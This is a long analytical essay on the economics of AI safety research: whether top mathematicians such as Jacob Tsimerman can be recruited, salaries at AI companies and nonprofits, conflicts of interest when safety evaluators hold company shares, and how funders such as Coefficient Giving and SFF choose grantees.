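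### Would they come?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that MIRI would certainly pay Terence Tao if he turned up wanting to work on the problem. But whenever Yudkowsky asked about making such an offer, his advisers told him that you can't pay people of Tao's ability to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that paying university professors to do this had not worked particularly well.

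Someone asked in reply whether Tao had refused an offer or people had just assumed he would, and it seems they had assumed it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says he told Tao that AI safety was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, so Tao has at least heard the case for changing subject. Tao was still at UCLA when OpenAI (2026) listed him as a speaker, with two of its staff, in a discussion of AI and mathematics posted in March.

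Supporters of the proposal pointed to eminent mathematicians who had taken well-paid work outside academia. John von Neumann reportedly charged very high rates for contract work. Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve a long-open problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had recruited four Fields medallists.

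These examples show that some top mathematicians will work for a company, but only Kumar's involves a large change of subject. Von Neumann already worked across several sciences. Colbourn himself noted that Huawei's medallists had stayed very close to their earlier research, much as the health researchers in Myers's study preferred familiar topics. Traders at a hedge fund also soon find out whether an idea makes money, and alignment can't offer such quick feedback.

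Leading mathematicians also care about terms other than pay. AI companies sometimes invite mathematicians to write test problems for their models, paying about $5,000 a problem. According to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford turned down one such invitation because he thought the testing should be broader, independent and public. He then helped set up such a test with colleagues who had no ties to AI companies.

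The best example for Colbourn's side is Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. Aaronson had said that he would need an irresistible technical problem before he worked on alignment. Readers of his blog then asked him what it would take. One forum user reported his answer as a year's leave for $500,000, a tenth of what Colbourn had in mind. Jan Leike of OpenAI made him an offer, and in 2022 Aaronson went to work on alignment there for a year. He had long known about alignment, so the offer didn't have to convince him that the problem existed. His case suggests that funders should ask researchers what they want before deciding that they are too expensive to hire.

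### Is there mathematics for them to do?

Someone at MIRI reportedly said that AI safety had few mathematical questions precise enough to work on. An offer of money might make a mathematician wonder whether the field had interesting questions, but it probably wouldn't be enough to change what they worked on.

Commenters on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, explained why such questions are hard to write. An AI choosing between two actions may need to work out what would follow if its program produced the action that it doesn't produce. This is rather like asking what would follow if 7 were an even number. Before anyone can prove theorems about such reasoning, someone has to decide what counts as doing it correctly, which is partly a philosophical question. Other questions can be stated exactly, but programs are so varied that mathematicians can prove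 very little about them in general. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agreed.

Yudkowsky thought that famous mathematicians might be the wrong people to hire anyway. In a passage that Colbourn quotes, he argued that "legible geniuses" tend to come from fields where people quickly learn whether an answer is right. That feedback makes their genius easy to recognize, but they may do much worse without it. Like Wentworth, he doubted that funders could tell good research from bad. He thought the geniuses couldn't either, and he didn't have the stamina to evaluate everything for them.

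Colbourn replied that this might be true but somebody should find out, and he offered to put in a significant part of his own wealth. A trial with one person would be cheap for a large funder, since $5 million is about half a per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody could easily tell whether the trial had worked, though a donor would at least learn who accepted and whether they stayed.

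Since then, people have put more effort into writing questions that mathematicians can use, as the UK AI Security Institute did for its Alignment Project. In the comments on the 2026 post, a mathematician called Lionel, apparently the Lionel Levine whose alignment theory FTX's fund had supported, announced a public collection of open problems grouped into eight research agendas. He generated its more than 100 pages with Claude and GPT while writing a survey. Another commenter doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. That objection still applies to a long list, because many of its problems could be well posed and still have little to do with making AI safe.

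### Fortunes for a few or posts for many

One forum user who had supported recruiting Tao came to think that secure jobs for young researchers would achieve more. The user proposed taking on many doctoral students, promising 80% of them research posts of three to five years, and then promising tenure to 80% of that group, so about 64% of the students would end up with permanent jobs. The user argued that brilliant mathematicians care a lot about having a stable position before they are 35, and that those who cared mainly about money would already be in finance. France, for example, pays its mathematicians poorly and still matters in the subject.

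This would not be cheap. Suppose that each person costs $100,000 a year, the Long-Term Future Fund's figure, and that a doctorate takes five years, a temporary post lasts four and a permanent one thirty. For an intake of 100 students, the donor pays for:

(100 × 5) + (80 × 4) + (64 × 30) = 2,740 person-years

That comes to $274 million before inflation, which would also pay for about 55 years of work at Colbourn's rate of $5 million a year. The choice between the plans therefore depends on whether a year of work by someone like Tao is worth more than 50 years of work by less famous people. It could be, if talent is as unequal as Daniel Kokotajlo suggested. But he was describing talent for alignment research, and a Fields Medal is evidence of talent for mathematics.

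Most of the 2,740 years would also come after 2035, which is too late if dangerous AI arrives within a few years. Students would need to believe that the donor could keep a promise for four decades, but the FTX fund, for example, lasted only nine months. A donor in a hurry could offer the same 100 students only the doctorate and the temporary post, for $82 million, but that offer would lack the permanent job meant to attract them.

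### Jacob Tsimerman

Tsimerman, 38, is a professor at the University of Toronto. He won his medal partly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, an important problem connecting geometry and number theory. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that he had grown increasingly concerned about AI over the past decade.

A year before the medal, he wrote about that concern with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans into five categories, and they say any such event would fall into at least one. They hoped that describing these futures publicly would build support for preventing them, and Tsimerman, as a number theorist,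 had no obvious financial reason to write the paper.

On 23 July 2026, at a press conference for the new medallists in Philadelphia, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The next day he told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he was using the publicity to direct as many people as he could into AI safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thought a machine learning lab was the best place for him to work on it. In August he discussed the decision on the podcast TOE. According to its description, he was leaving academia temporarily and grieving as he did so.

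Less than seven weeks after the press conference, Tsimerman and Critch announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, with Tsimerman as scientific director. Accounts differ on whether he took the OpenAI job. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) says that he took leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI. *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* (Jackson), a November interview with Tsimerman in a German newspaper, says that he founded MAISI instead. MAISI plans to work with OpenAI and other AI companies.

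Finding money was evidently not the hard part once a Fields medallist wanted to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million grant for the institute 12 days after its first conversation about it, while scientists who applied to the Alignment Project waited more than five months after the deadline for the results.

### What the institute offers

MAISI's first full research semester begins in January 2027. Hemmadi reports that the institute will bring together up to 30 mathematics faculty for a semester to learn from and work with people who develop advanced AI. Jackson describes recruitment of dozens of theorists, from computer science, physics and other fields as well as mathematics, and says MAISI is still looking for more donors.

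Tsimerman told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working without knowing the answers. One of his questions is how to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, what it has learned and how it makes decisions. The institute, MAISI, will have seminars, working groups and guest lectures, like a university department. When speed matters, its researchers will publish lecture notes or blog posts rather than wait for peer review. Tsimerman says MAISI would be "thrilled to be scooped" by somebody who made superintelligence safe before the institute opened.

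Neither Be Giant nor Hemmadi names anyone the founders have recruited or says what recruits will earn, but the grant is too small for MAISI to attract people with fortunes. If MAISI spent all $10 million on 30 people in its first semester, it would have about $333,000 for each of them, to cover pay, offices, staff and computing. Colbourn's rate of $5 million a year comes to about $1.7 million for a four-month semester. If the grant has to last for three semesters of that size, MAISI would have about $111,000 per person each semester, which is close to what a well-paid American professor already earns in four months.

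A professor can easily try the field by taking a semester's leave, since she keeps her tenure and students and can go home if she finds nothing useful to do. She also gets colleagues who understand her mathematics, and a Fields medallist's involvement makes the move easier to explain to her department. Some mathematicians may need little more encouragement. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, a six-week programme in late 2025, began from the view that many mathematicians wanted to contribute.

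The grant probably changed little for Tsimerman himself, except perhaps where he works, because without it he would presumably have worked on safety at OpenAI. His case fits the advisers' view that interest has to come first, but it doesn't show that a large offer would fail with someone less worried than he was. The grant's effect on the 30 visitors could be much larger, since most of them would otherwise spend the spring on ordinary mathematics.

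### What mathematicians give up now

Leaving mathematics meant giving up more in 2021 than it does now. As recently as February 2026, Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, reassured a worried high school student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". The Indian Express reports that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. But in May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, one of the best-known problems in discrete geometry. In July a mathematician at Anthropic said that the company's Claude Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and soon afterwards OpenAI claimed to have resolved ten more major open problems.

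In September OpenAI released what it said was a solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Problems. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reports that mathematicians working independently also claimed credit, but had relied on advanced models too.

Tsimerman expects that AI will very soon be much better than people at what professional mathematicians do now. This may matter more to him than to most. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, and an AI that solves them before him takes that away.

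The effect on recruitment is easy to write down. Let v be the extra pay per year that a mathematician would want for giving up mathematics, if she had no particular interest in the new job. Let m be the pay she would sacrifice to work on AI safety because she thinks it important. A funder then has to offer her a rise of at least:

v − m

Suppose v is $1 million and m is $100,000, so she would want a pay rise of $900,000. If she comes to believe that AI will soon beat her to most of her results, v might fall to $400,000, and if the same news makes her more afraid of AI, m might increase to $300,000. A pay rise of $100,000 would then be enough, even if donors had done nothing. For Tsimerman, v − m may well have been negative, so he would have moved even for less pay.

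Many mathematicians don't feel this way. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same ceremony, expects AI to fill in technical details while people invent theories, and thinks the joy of studying mathematics will remain. Most of the others Understanding AI quotes use AI as a tool in their own projects. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon said that early-career researchers are generally more anxious because they are less established. AI's progress may therefore weaken attachment to mathematics more among the young researchers the forum user wanted to hire than among people like Tao.

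It also makes mathematicians easier for AI companies to recruit. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician wrote that senior colleagues were leaving for the leading AI companies without having spent five minutes thinking about extreme risks. Ken Ono, a prominent number theorist, left the University of Virginia for Axiom Math, a start-up that develops AI tools for checking proofs. He told Physics Today that his salary was similar to his previous one, though he also has shares in the company, which investors have valued at $1.6 billion.

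The mathematician who wrote the post thought it would be much easier to talk colleagues out of joining such companies than to turn them into alignment researchers. The mathematician had already persuaded about 20 people in private conversations to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%. These conversations cost almost nothing, but they depended on trust between colleagues, so the mathematician was reluctant to try them with people they hardly knew.

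Tsimerman disagrees with mathematicians who say that AI won't be good at building new theories, because people said the same about research mathematics. If he is right, AI may soon surpass the recruits at his own institute, MAISI, in alignment theory too, so a donor who wants their help has to pay for it now. In the meantime, AI that can prove theorems makes it more valuable to turn vague worries about AI into exact questions, which is the part of the work that has held mathematicians back.

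### Who else has moved, and who will stay?

Mike Winer, a 30-year-old former physics prodigy, gives much the same reason as Tsimerman. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times report, says that fear of AI led him to leave a promising career in 2024 for the eight-person Alignment Research Center. A visiting statistician from Berkeley told Winer that AI could solve in hours problems the statistician had expected to spend years on. Winer said that he had been through that too and that it hurts your pride, but that he was much more worried that he and everyone he knew would die.

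Tsimerman's case alone can't show whether leading mathematicians can be hired with money, and adding Winer and Aaronson doesn't help much, because the news doesn't cover people who considered changing fields and stayed. Tsimerman was also unusually likely to move, having already published a paper on how AI could kill everyone.

A funder could learn more about whether leading mathematicians can be hired by making ten of them a serious offer through a respected university. If they all refused, the funder would have spent hardly any money. But Colbourn feared that an offer from a lone crypto millionaire would look like the work of a crackpot and harm the field's reputation.

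Some evidence will come sooner, when MAISI's first visitors decide whether to stay in AI safety. If the whole $10 million paid for one semester and ten of the 30 visitors stayed, each would have cost $1 million, twice Halcyon's largest transition grant. If it paid for three semesters and ten people stayed from each, the cost would be about $333,000 per person. Those who stay will need jobs, and one place they could look is Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far.

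## How does pay at AI companies affect where safety researchers work?

AI companies usually pay safety researchers more than other employers do, mainly because they add shares to the salary. A few nonprofits now offer nearly the same salary without the shares, while universities and governments pay far less. The companies also have the newest models and the most computing power, so a nonprofit that matched their pay could still lose people to them.

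### What the jobs pay

The closest comparison is between two March 2026 advertisements for researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) offered a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, and Anthropic also gives its full-time staff shares. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026) offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and said METR might pay exceptional people much more, but METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to give. METR's *Careers* calls its salaries "competitive with top AI labs". This is accurate when compared with OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, which offers a salary of $250,000 to $445,000 plus shares.

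Pay at other nonprofits varies widely. FAR.AI is at the low end, offering $120,000 to $190,000 for its *Research Scientist* role. Center for AI Safety's *Senior Research Scientist* role is in the middle, and the pay range for Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)* is wide enough to cover most of the others. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* has the highest maximum pay, though most strong scientists would join at one of its two lowest grades.

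The nearest equivalent posts at public employers are UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) at NIST, the American standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* closed to applicants in June 2026.

| Employer | Annual salary | Shares | Date of advertisement |
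|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $350,000–500,000 | Yes | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | $250,000–445,000 | Yes | Undated |
| METR | $250,000–450,000 | No | March 2026 |
| Resolution | $236,000–930,000 (usually $236,000 or $346,000) | No | September 2026 |
| Alignment Research Center | $150,000–400,000 | No | 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | $200,000–250,000 | No | Undated |
| FAR.AI | $120,000–190,000 | No | Undated |
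| NIST | $121,785–197,200 | No | February 2026 |
| UC Berkeley | $124,200–156,000 | No | February 2026 |
| UK AISI | £85,000–95,000 (about $113,000–127,000) | No | June 2026 |

The jobs differ in seniority, so the table is only a rough guide. The British row shows the grade at which UK AISI expected to hire, though its full scale runs from £65,000 to £145,000. An undated Anthropic advertisement for a research job listed a salary of £250,000 to £270,000, nearly three times the salary in the British row, plus shares. UK AISI has a generous pension, but its 28.97% contribution applies to only part of the salary and adds about £12,800 a year at the grade shown.

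METR's pay used to be much further behind Anthropic's. An older, undated METR advertisement offered $158,000 to $276,000, and the midpoint of METR's range has since risen by about 61%. Anthropic once offered $315,000 to $340,000 for what looks like the same alignment job, and the midpoint of its range has risen by about 30%. The Alignment Research Center hasn't changed its range since 2023, when its *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* gave the same figures, so inflation alone has made the offer less attractive.

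### What shares add over four years

None of these advertisements gives the size of the share grant, so comparing total pay requires an assumption. Suppose a researcher could join Anthropic at $425,000 a year, the middle of its salary range, and receive shares worth $1.2 million in equal parts over four years, or join METR at $350,000 a year, the middle of its range. Ignoring tax, pay rises and benefits, her salary over the four years would total $1.7 million at Anthropic and $1.4 million at METR.

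| Value of the shares she receives | Four-year total at Anthropic | Gap with METR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.7 million | $0.3 million |
| $0.6 million | $2.3 million | $0.9 million |
| $1.2 million | $2.9 million | $1.5 million |
| $2.4 million | $4.1 million | $2.7 million |

A researcher who stayed at UC Berkeley for four years on $140,100, the middle of its pay range, would earn about $560,000, or $2.3 million less than at Anthropic. Anthropic shares, at their assumed value, account for four fifths of this gap. The Berkeley post is also initially for only one year.

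Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, someone with a job offer there can look up what the shares are worth, and will eventually be able to sell them on the stock market. But early employees made their fortunes because the company's value rose so much. For a new employee's shares to double from the offer price, Anthropic would have to be worth about $3 trillion.

### Why matching the pay may not be enough

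A nonprofit would have to pay about $725,000 a year in cash to match the Anthropic offer in this example. McAleese counted roughly 330 technical staff at nonprofits and startups in 2025. If they all earned METR's $350,000, raising their pay to $725,000 would cost about $124 million a year, an eighth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. The actual cost would be higher because many of them earn much less than $350,000.

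The companies could then raise their own offers, and if they did, donors would be outbid. Paying each of the 119 safety staff whom Glass.ai found at Anthropic another $1 million a year would cost $119 million a year, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

The companies also offer some things that are hard for donors to buy. A safety researcher at OpenAI can work on a model during training, and OpenAI wants its alignment scientists to put successful methods into the models it releases. An outsider has to persuade someone at the company to adopt her findings. Anthropic describes its research as "big science", with everyone working on a few large projects. Few nonprofits can offer as much computing power for experiments, or dozens of colleagues to learn from who work on similar problems.

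Resolution, the new nonprofit in the table, acknowledges that joining a company would have solved several of its problems, including access to models and knowledge of how companies train them. Its founders expect companies to withhold some of their newest models from the public for long periods. A company may share them only with outside groups that have strong security, which small groups struggle to afford.

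The founders chose independence anyway. They think that if they find only evidence that alignment is very hard, they can speak out about it more forcefully from outside the companies. They also think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work on current models would distract them even if a company promised them freedom.

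UK AISI attracts researchers in another way, by giving them access to several companies' models before release and to written reasoning that the companies don't publish. A researcher at Anthropic would mostly see Anthropic's. UK AISI says its technical staff include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and given its pay scale, many of them must have taken a large pay cut. Nobody seems to have published how many people turned down a company offer to join UK AISI, or how many have left for a company job.

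Government pay may leave some posts hard to fill. NIST advertised a job under a hiring rule for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates", though the rule applies to the whole occupation and doesn't show that this particular job was hard to fill.

### Should people who judge a model's safety own shares?

Being paid in shares also affects researchers' incentives after they join a company. A 2024 forum post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, points out that AI companies pay nearly all their staff partly in shares, including those who decide whether a model is safe enough to build or release. If the company stops releasing models, its shares will probably fall, so the staff responsible for warning that a model is unsafe could lose large sums by doing so. The post proposes paying them in cash.

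Staff on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models, are well paid even before shares. *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team, Emerging Risks* gives a salary range of $350,000 to $850,000. If someone on such a team held $1.2 million in shares and a delayed release cut the share price by 5%, she would lose $60,000.

Owning shares can give a safety researcher a financial reason to be careful, if a disaster is likely enough and the company would pay for it. Suppose releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless, while delaying it is certain to reduce their value by 5%. A shareholder who thought only about money would release the model, because she would compare an expected loss of 1% with a loss of 5% and ignore the harm to everyone else.

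Another reply is that $60,000 may not sway someone who took the job because she was worried about AI. Ordinary changes in share price can easily exceed that amount. For example, Anthropic's shares fell by almost 10% between their first day's close and 23 November. Even so, a conflict of interest can affect people's judgement without their noticing, and outsiders can't tell whether it has.

Paying an evaluator in cash instead of shares doesn't remove every pressure on her. She still depends on the company for her job and promotion, and she works with colleagues whose shares would fall if she objected. She may also refuse the terms. If she expects the shares to double, she will want about $2.4 million in cash to replace $1.2 million in shares, and if the company offers less, she might move to a team with no say over releases.

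Cost shouldn't be an obstacle to paying safety staff in cash instead of shares. Replacing $300,000 a year in shares for each of Anthropic's 119 safety staff would cost about $36 million a year. A commenter on the post said the change looked easy unless companies had incentives that people claim they don't have. On this view, the proposal is useful even if companies ignore it, because outsiders can learn something about the companies from their response.

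Neither Anthropic's advertisement nor OpenAI's offers a cash-only version of the job. But according to Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist*, a job-board profile that may be out of date, Anthropic matches what staff pledge to charity, up to half of their share grant. If the evaluator pledges half of her $1.2 million, she has $600,000 of her own at stake.

But pledging makes the conflict worse for someone who cares about the charity as much as about her own wealth. With the one-to-one match for newer employees, the charity stands to get $1.2 million. She also keeps $600,000, so $1.8 million that she cares about now depends on the share price. With the three-to-one match for longer-serving staff, the total is $3 million.

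When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, it required the trustees to have no financial stake in the company. This shows that Anthropic accepts the principle that overseers should be financially independent, though the trustees don't test models.

Funders and governments have taken other precautions. NIST requires the scientist it hires to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. Manifund says that when Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, by default they give any shares they receive to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that a funder of AI policy work doesn't lose money if the shares fall in value.

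Outside evaluators have no shares in the AI companies to lose, which is a good reason to pay for some outside evaluation, but they aren't fully independent of the companies' fortunes. Redwood Research helped investigate OpenAI's agents, and Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money from Redwood's funder depends partly on AI companies' share listings.

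### How funders are competing

Coefficient Giving has responded by encouraging nonprofits it trusts to ask for more money for salaries. Resolution is the largest example so far. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and then as chief scientist at UK AISI, started Resolution with colleagues from UK AISI and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution works on mathematical theories of alignment and uses AI to do some of the research.

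According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder for now. Part of the money will go to researchers outside Resolution and to services the whole field uses.

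Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally pay but can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Its lowest grade for research scientists pays $236,000, more than the top of UK AISI's scale, about $193,000. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists an operations job at Resolution for $198,000, more than FAR.AI's maximum for a research scientist. Other nonprofits may now have to match these salaries or lose staff, as Goolsbee's work on subsidies would suggest.

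At launch, Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. By August 2026 it had nearly 30, according to *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Resolution advertised the operations job as helping it grow to more than 60 within six months. At $346,000 each, 60 people would cost about $21 million a year in salaries. The $108 million would cover those salaries for about five years if Resolution spent nothing on computing, but computing is central to its plans.

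Coefficient Giving also wants people to start new organisations. *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders, describes the lack of talented people as the main obstacle to progress. Coefficient Giving also has scouts looking for candidates, pays a bounty to people who refer a successful founder, and plans workshops and pitch days. Starting grants go up to $2 million, and Manifund lists a second level of $2 million to $20 million and a third that goes above $200 million.

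Some of the people Coefficient Giving most wants work at AI companies, and it thinks many of them could do more good by starting their own projects. It says it is looking for people who care more about solving big problems than about making big profits. That is sensible, because a nonprofit can't give its founder shares that might make her rich.

Leaving a company can be expensive. In the earlier example, a researcher who leaves Anthropic after two years gives up the $600,000 in shares she would have received over the next two. Some researchers may find it easier to leave once the lock-up on Anthropic's shares ends and they can sell those they already have, because someone with a few million dollars in the bank can afford to work for what METR or Resolution pays.

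### Do these offers add researchers or move them?

Resolution started mostly with people who already worked in AI safety, from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, which has since merged into it. Its founders admit that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

A hire from another safety employer can still add someone to the field if a newcomer gets the job that the person left. Suppose an organisation makes h hires, a share a of them come from outside AI safety, and each post left empty elsewhere has a chance b of going to a newcomer. If those outsiders and newcomers would not have entered the field otherwise, then:

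people added = h × (a + (1 − a) × b)

If 60 hires include 20 people from outside the field, and newcomers fill half of the 40 posts the others leave, the field gains 40 people. If newcomers fill only a tenth of those posts, because the old employers also need experienced people, it gains 24. If, in addition, only a tenth of the hires come from outside the field, it gains about 11. A merger leaves no vacancies, so the Timaeus staff who joined Resolution didn't open up jobs for anyone else.

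Resolution's founders expect to help the field mainly by making researchers more productive, rather than by adding more of them. They think people working on different theories will make faster progress in one building than they would by exchanging ideas every six months. If the move makes a researcher twice as productive, the field gains as much as if it had added someone equally good.

Beginners may be hurt most. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and it says it may inadvertently reduce their opportunities. When a senior researcher leaves a small group that trains newcomers, the group loses her supervision. Resolution has asked for ideas about how the field could create jobs for younger researchers, but the extra $52 million is partly a reward for hiring, wherever the recruits come from.

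People also move from nonprofits to companies. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had worked on AI risk at Coefficient Giving's predecessor, announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Commenters on his announcement linked to the argument for paying evaluators in cash. The move brought him closer to the models and made him answerable to a different employer, but it didn't change the number of people working on AI risk.

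Moves in the other direction could do more to grow the field. When a safety researcher leaves Anthropic to start a nonprofit, Anthropic can afford to replace her, and her new organisation can hire people too. It is better still if Tailwind persuades someone who was making models more capable, because that moves a person from capabilities work into safety. Coefficient Giving could help answer the question by publishing where its new organisations' staff worked before and who took their old jobs.

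### Does higher pay attract less committed people?

Some people in the field worry that high salaries will attract researchers who don't care much about safety. Commitment matters more here than in most jobs because alignment research is hard to check. An uncommitted researcher might choose projects that look impressive but don't help, or leave for a capabilities team for higher pay. The best evidence on pay and commitment comes from governments recruiting for jobs quite unlike AI research.

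In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested whether higher pay attracts people who care less about public service. The Mexican government was hiring people to work on development in some of the country's poorest municipalities, and the economists randomly varied the salary advertised at different recruitment sites, offering 3,750 pesos a month at some and 5,000 at others. The higher salary attracted applicants who did better on intelligence tests and had earned more in earlier jobs. These applicants scored no lower on a questionnaire about their interest in public service, and people offered the higher salary were more likely to accept the job.

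The authors estimated that a 10% rise in pay would give this employer about 20% more workers. This elasticity of 2 can't be used for e in the earlier supply model, because that model describes a whole field. One employer can attract people from its competitors, as Resolution did, but a field has to recruit them from outside. The experiment also provides more evidence about who took the jobs than about how well they did them.

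In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee studied recruits' work after they were hired. Zambia was hiring community health workers for a new post. Recruitment posters stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. Once hired, all the recruits had the same pay and prospects, so any difference in their work came from who had applied.

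The career posters attracted some less public-spirited applicants, but mainly among the less able, whom the government didn't hire. The people it hired were more able than those from the other districts and just as public-spirited. They made 29% more home visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by about a quarter.

The Zambian result is encouraging for employers who want to offer more, but the posters changed the career prospects that applicants saw, not their pay. The result also depended on the government choosing well among applicants. A safety nonprofit can test programming skill, but it is much worse at predicting who will do good research, as MATS's experience shows. Resolution asks applicants why they want to work on alignment, but an ambitious person with little interest in safety could write a good answer. A nonprofit also can't check its choices afterwards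 by counting home visits, as the Zambian study did.

Advertising higher pay can also put committed people off. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that when a new health job in Uganda looked more lucrative, people thought it would do less for the community, and those who cared most about helping were less likely to apply. This seems less likely in AI safety, where applicants can read an organisation's research and often know its staff. It could still matter for a new organisation known mainly for its salaries.

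All three experiments concerned jobs with modest pay, so they don't show what happens when an employer raises its offer from $350,000 to $725,000. Someone who turns down $350,000 may be supporting a large family or comparing the offer with one from a company, but she may also care more about money than about the work.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) examines a choice closer to the one safety researchers face. Stern collected job offers made to biologists finishing their postdoctoral training. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money. Employers who let scientists publish and pursue their own research offered roughly a quarter less, so scientists who chose that freedom gave up salary for it.

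If safety researchers would accept a quarter less pay for more research freedom, an employer offering that freedom could match Anthropic's $425,000 salary with about $319,000. METR pays more than that, at $350,000. With shares included, however, Anthropic offers $725,000 a year, and matching that would take about $544,000. On these figures, research freedom makes up for the difference in salary but not for the shares.

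The discount could be larger or smaller in AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their safety research, so publication wouldn't set a nonprofit apart, but freedom to choose topics and to criticise the companies in public could. A theorist whose subject interests few companies might give up much more than a quarter of her pay to work at Resolution. Someone who wants to change how the newest models are trained may feel freer at Anthropic, and a nonprofit would have to pay her extra to leave.

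## How do funders' choices affect who enters and what they study?

Most of the money for AI safety research comes from funders who look for projects themselves. Only six of the 13 funders Manifund lists take general applications. Those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, 8% of the total for all 13. The other seven mostly approach people directly or invite proposals on topics they have chosen. A newcomer's chances therefore depend partly on whether a funder has heard of her, and a few dozen people strongly influence which subjects she can get funding to study.

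### Finding people, or waiting for them to apply

Coefficient Giving's grantmakers usually find projects through their own research. A grantmaker who knows an area well can notice that an organisation is missing and look for someone to start it, which Coefficient Giving considers part of the job. Its staff also encouraged Redwood Research and Epoch AI to propose bigger plans. A committee that only reviews the applications it receives can't seek out founders or encourage bigger plans in this way. But staff research favours people the grantmakers already know, or who know someone they trust, so able people outside those networks may get no funding because no grantmaker thinks of them.

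Open applications help newcomers because they don't need an introduction to the funder. Jan Beckers's fund, for example, asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and aims to give a first response within 21 days. Such applications favour people who write good proposals and have earlier work to show, so a physicist who has never trained a language model may still look weak beside someone who has just finished a fellowship.

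A third method is regranting, in which a funder gives selected people a budget and lets them decide which grants to make. Manifund hosts several regrantors. One of them, the trader and forecaster Marcus Abramovitch, leads the Falcon Fund, which mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within a week. A regrantor can act on things that would be hard to prove to a committee, such as having worked with the applicant for a month. This favours people the regrantors already know, so a funder who picks regrantors from different circles will reach more kinds of people.

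### How the S-process works

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines several people's judgements without requiring them to agree. Its method is called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the process.

Applicants to SFF can use the same form to request a Speculation Grant, which is paid faster and outside the main round. About 40 regrantors, whom SFF calls Speculators, can approve these grants from individual budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A Speculation Grant guarantees its recipient a place in the main round. According to Manifund, SFF says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one.

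The round's evaluators then skim the applications and choose some to investigate. For each project, an evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at different grant sizes. The evaluators discuss and revise their estimates. Software then gives each evaluator a series of turns to allocate money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), using that evaluator's estimates on each turn to find the best use of the next sum. The funder decides how much to trust each evaluator. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), he could also adjust the final amounts.

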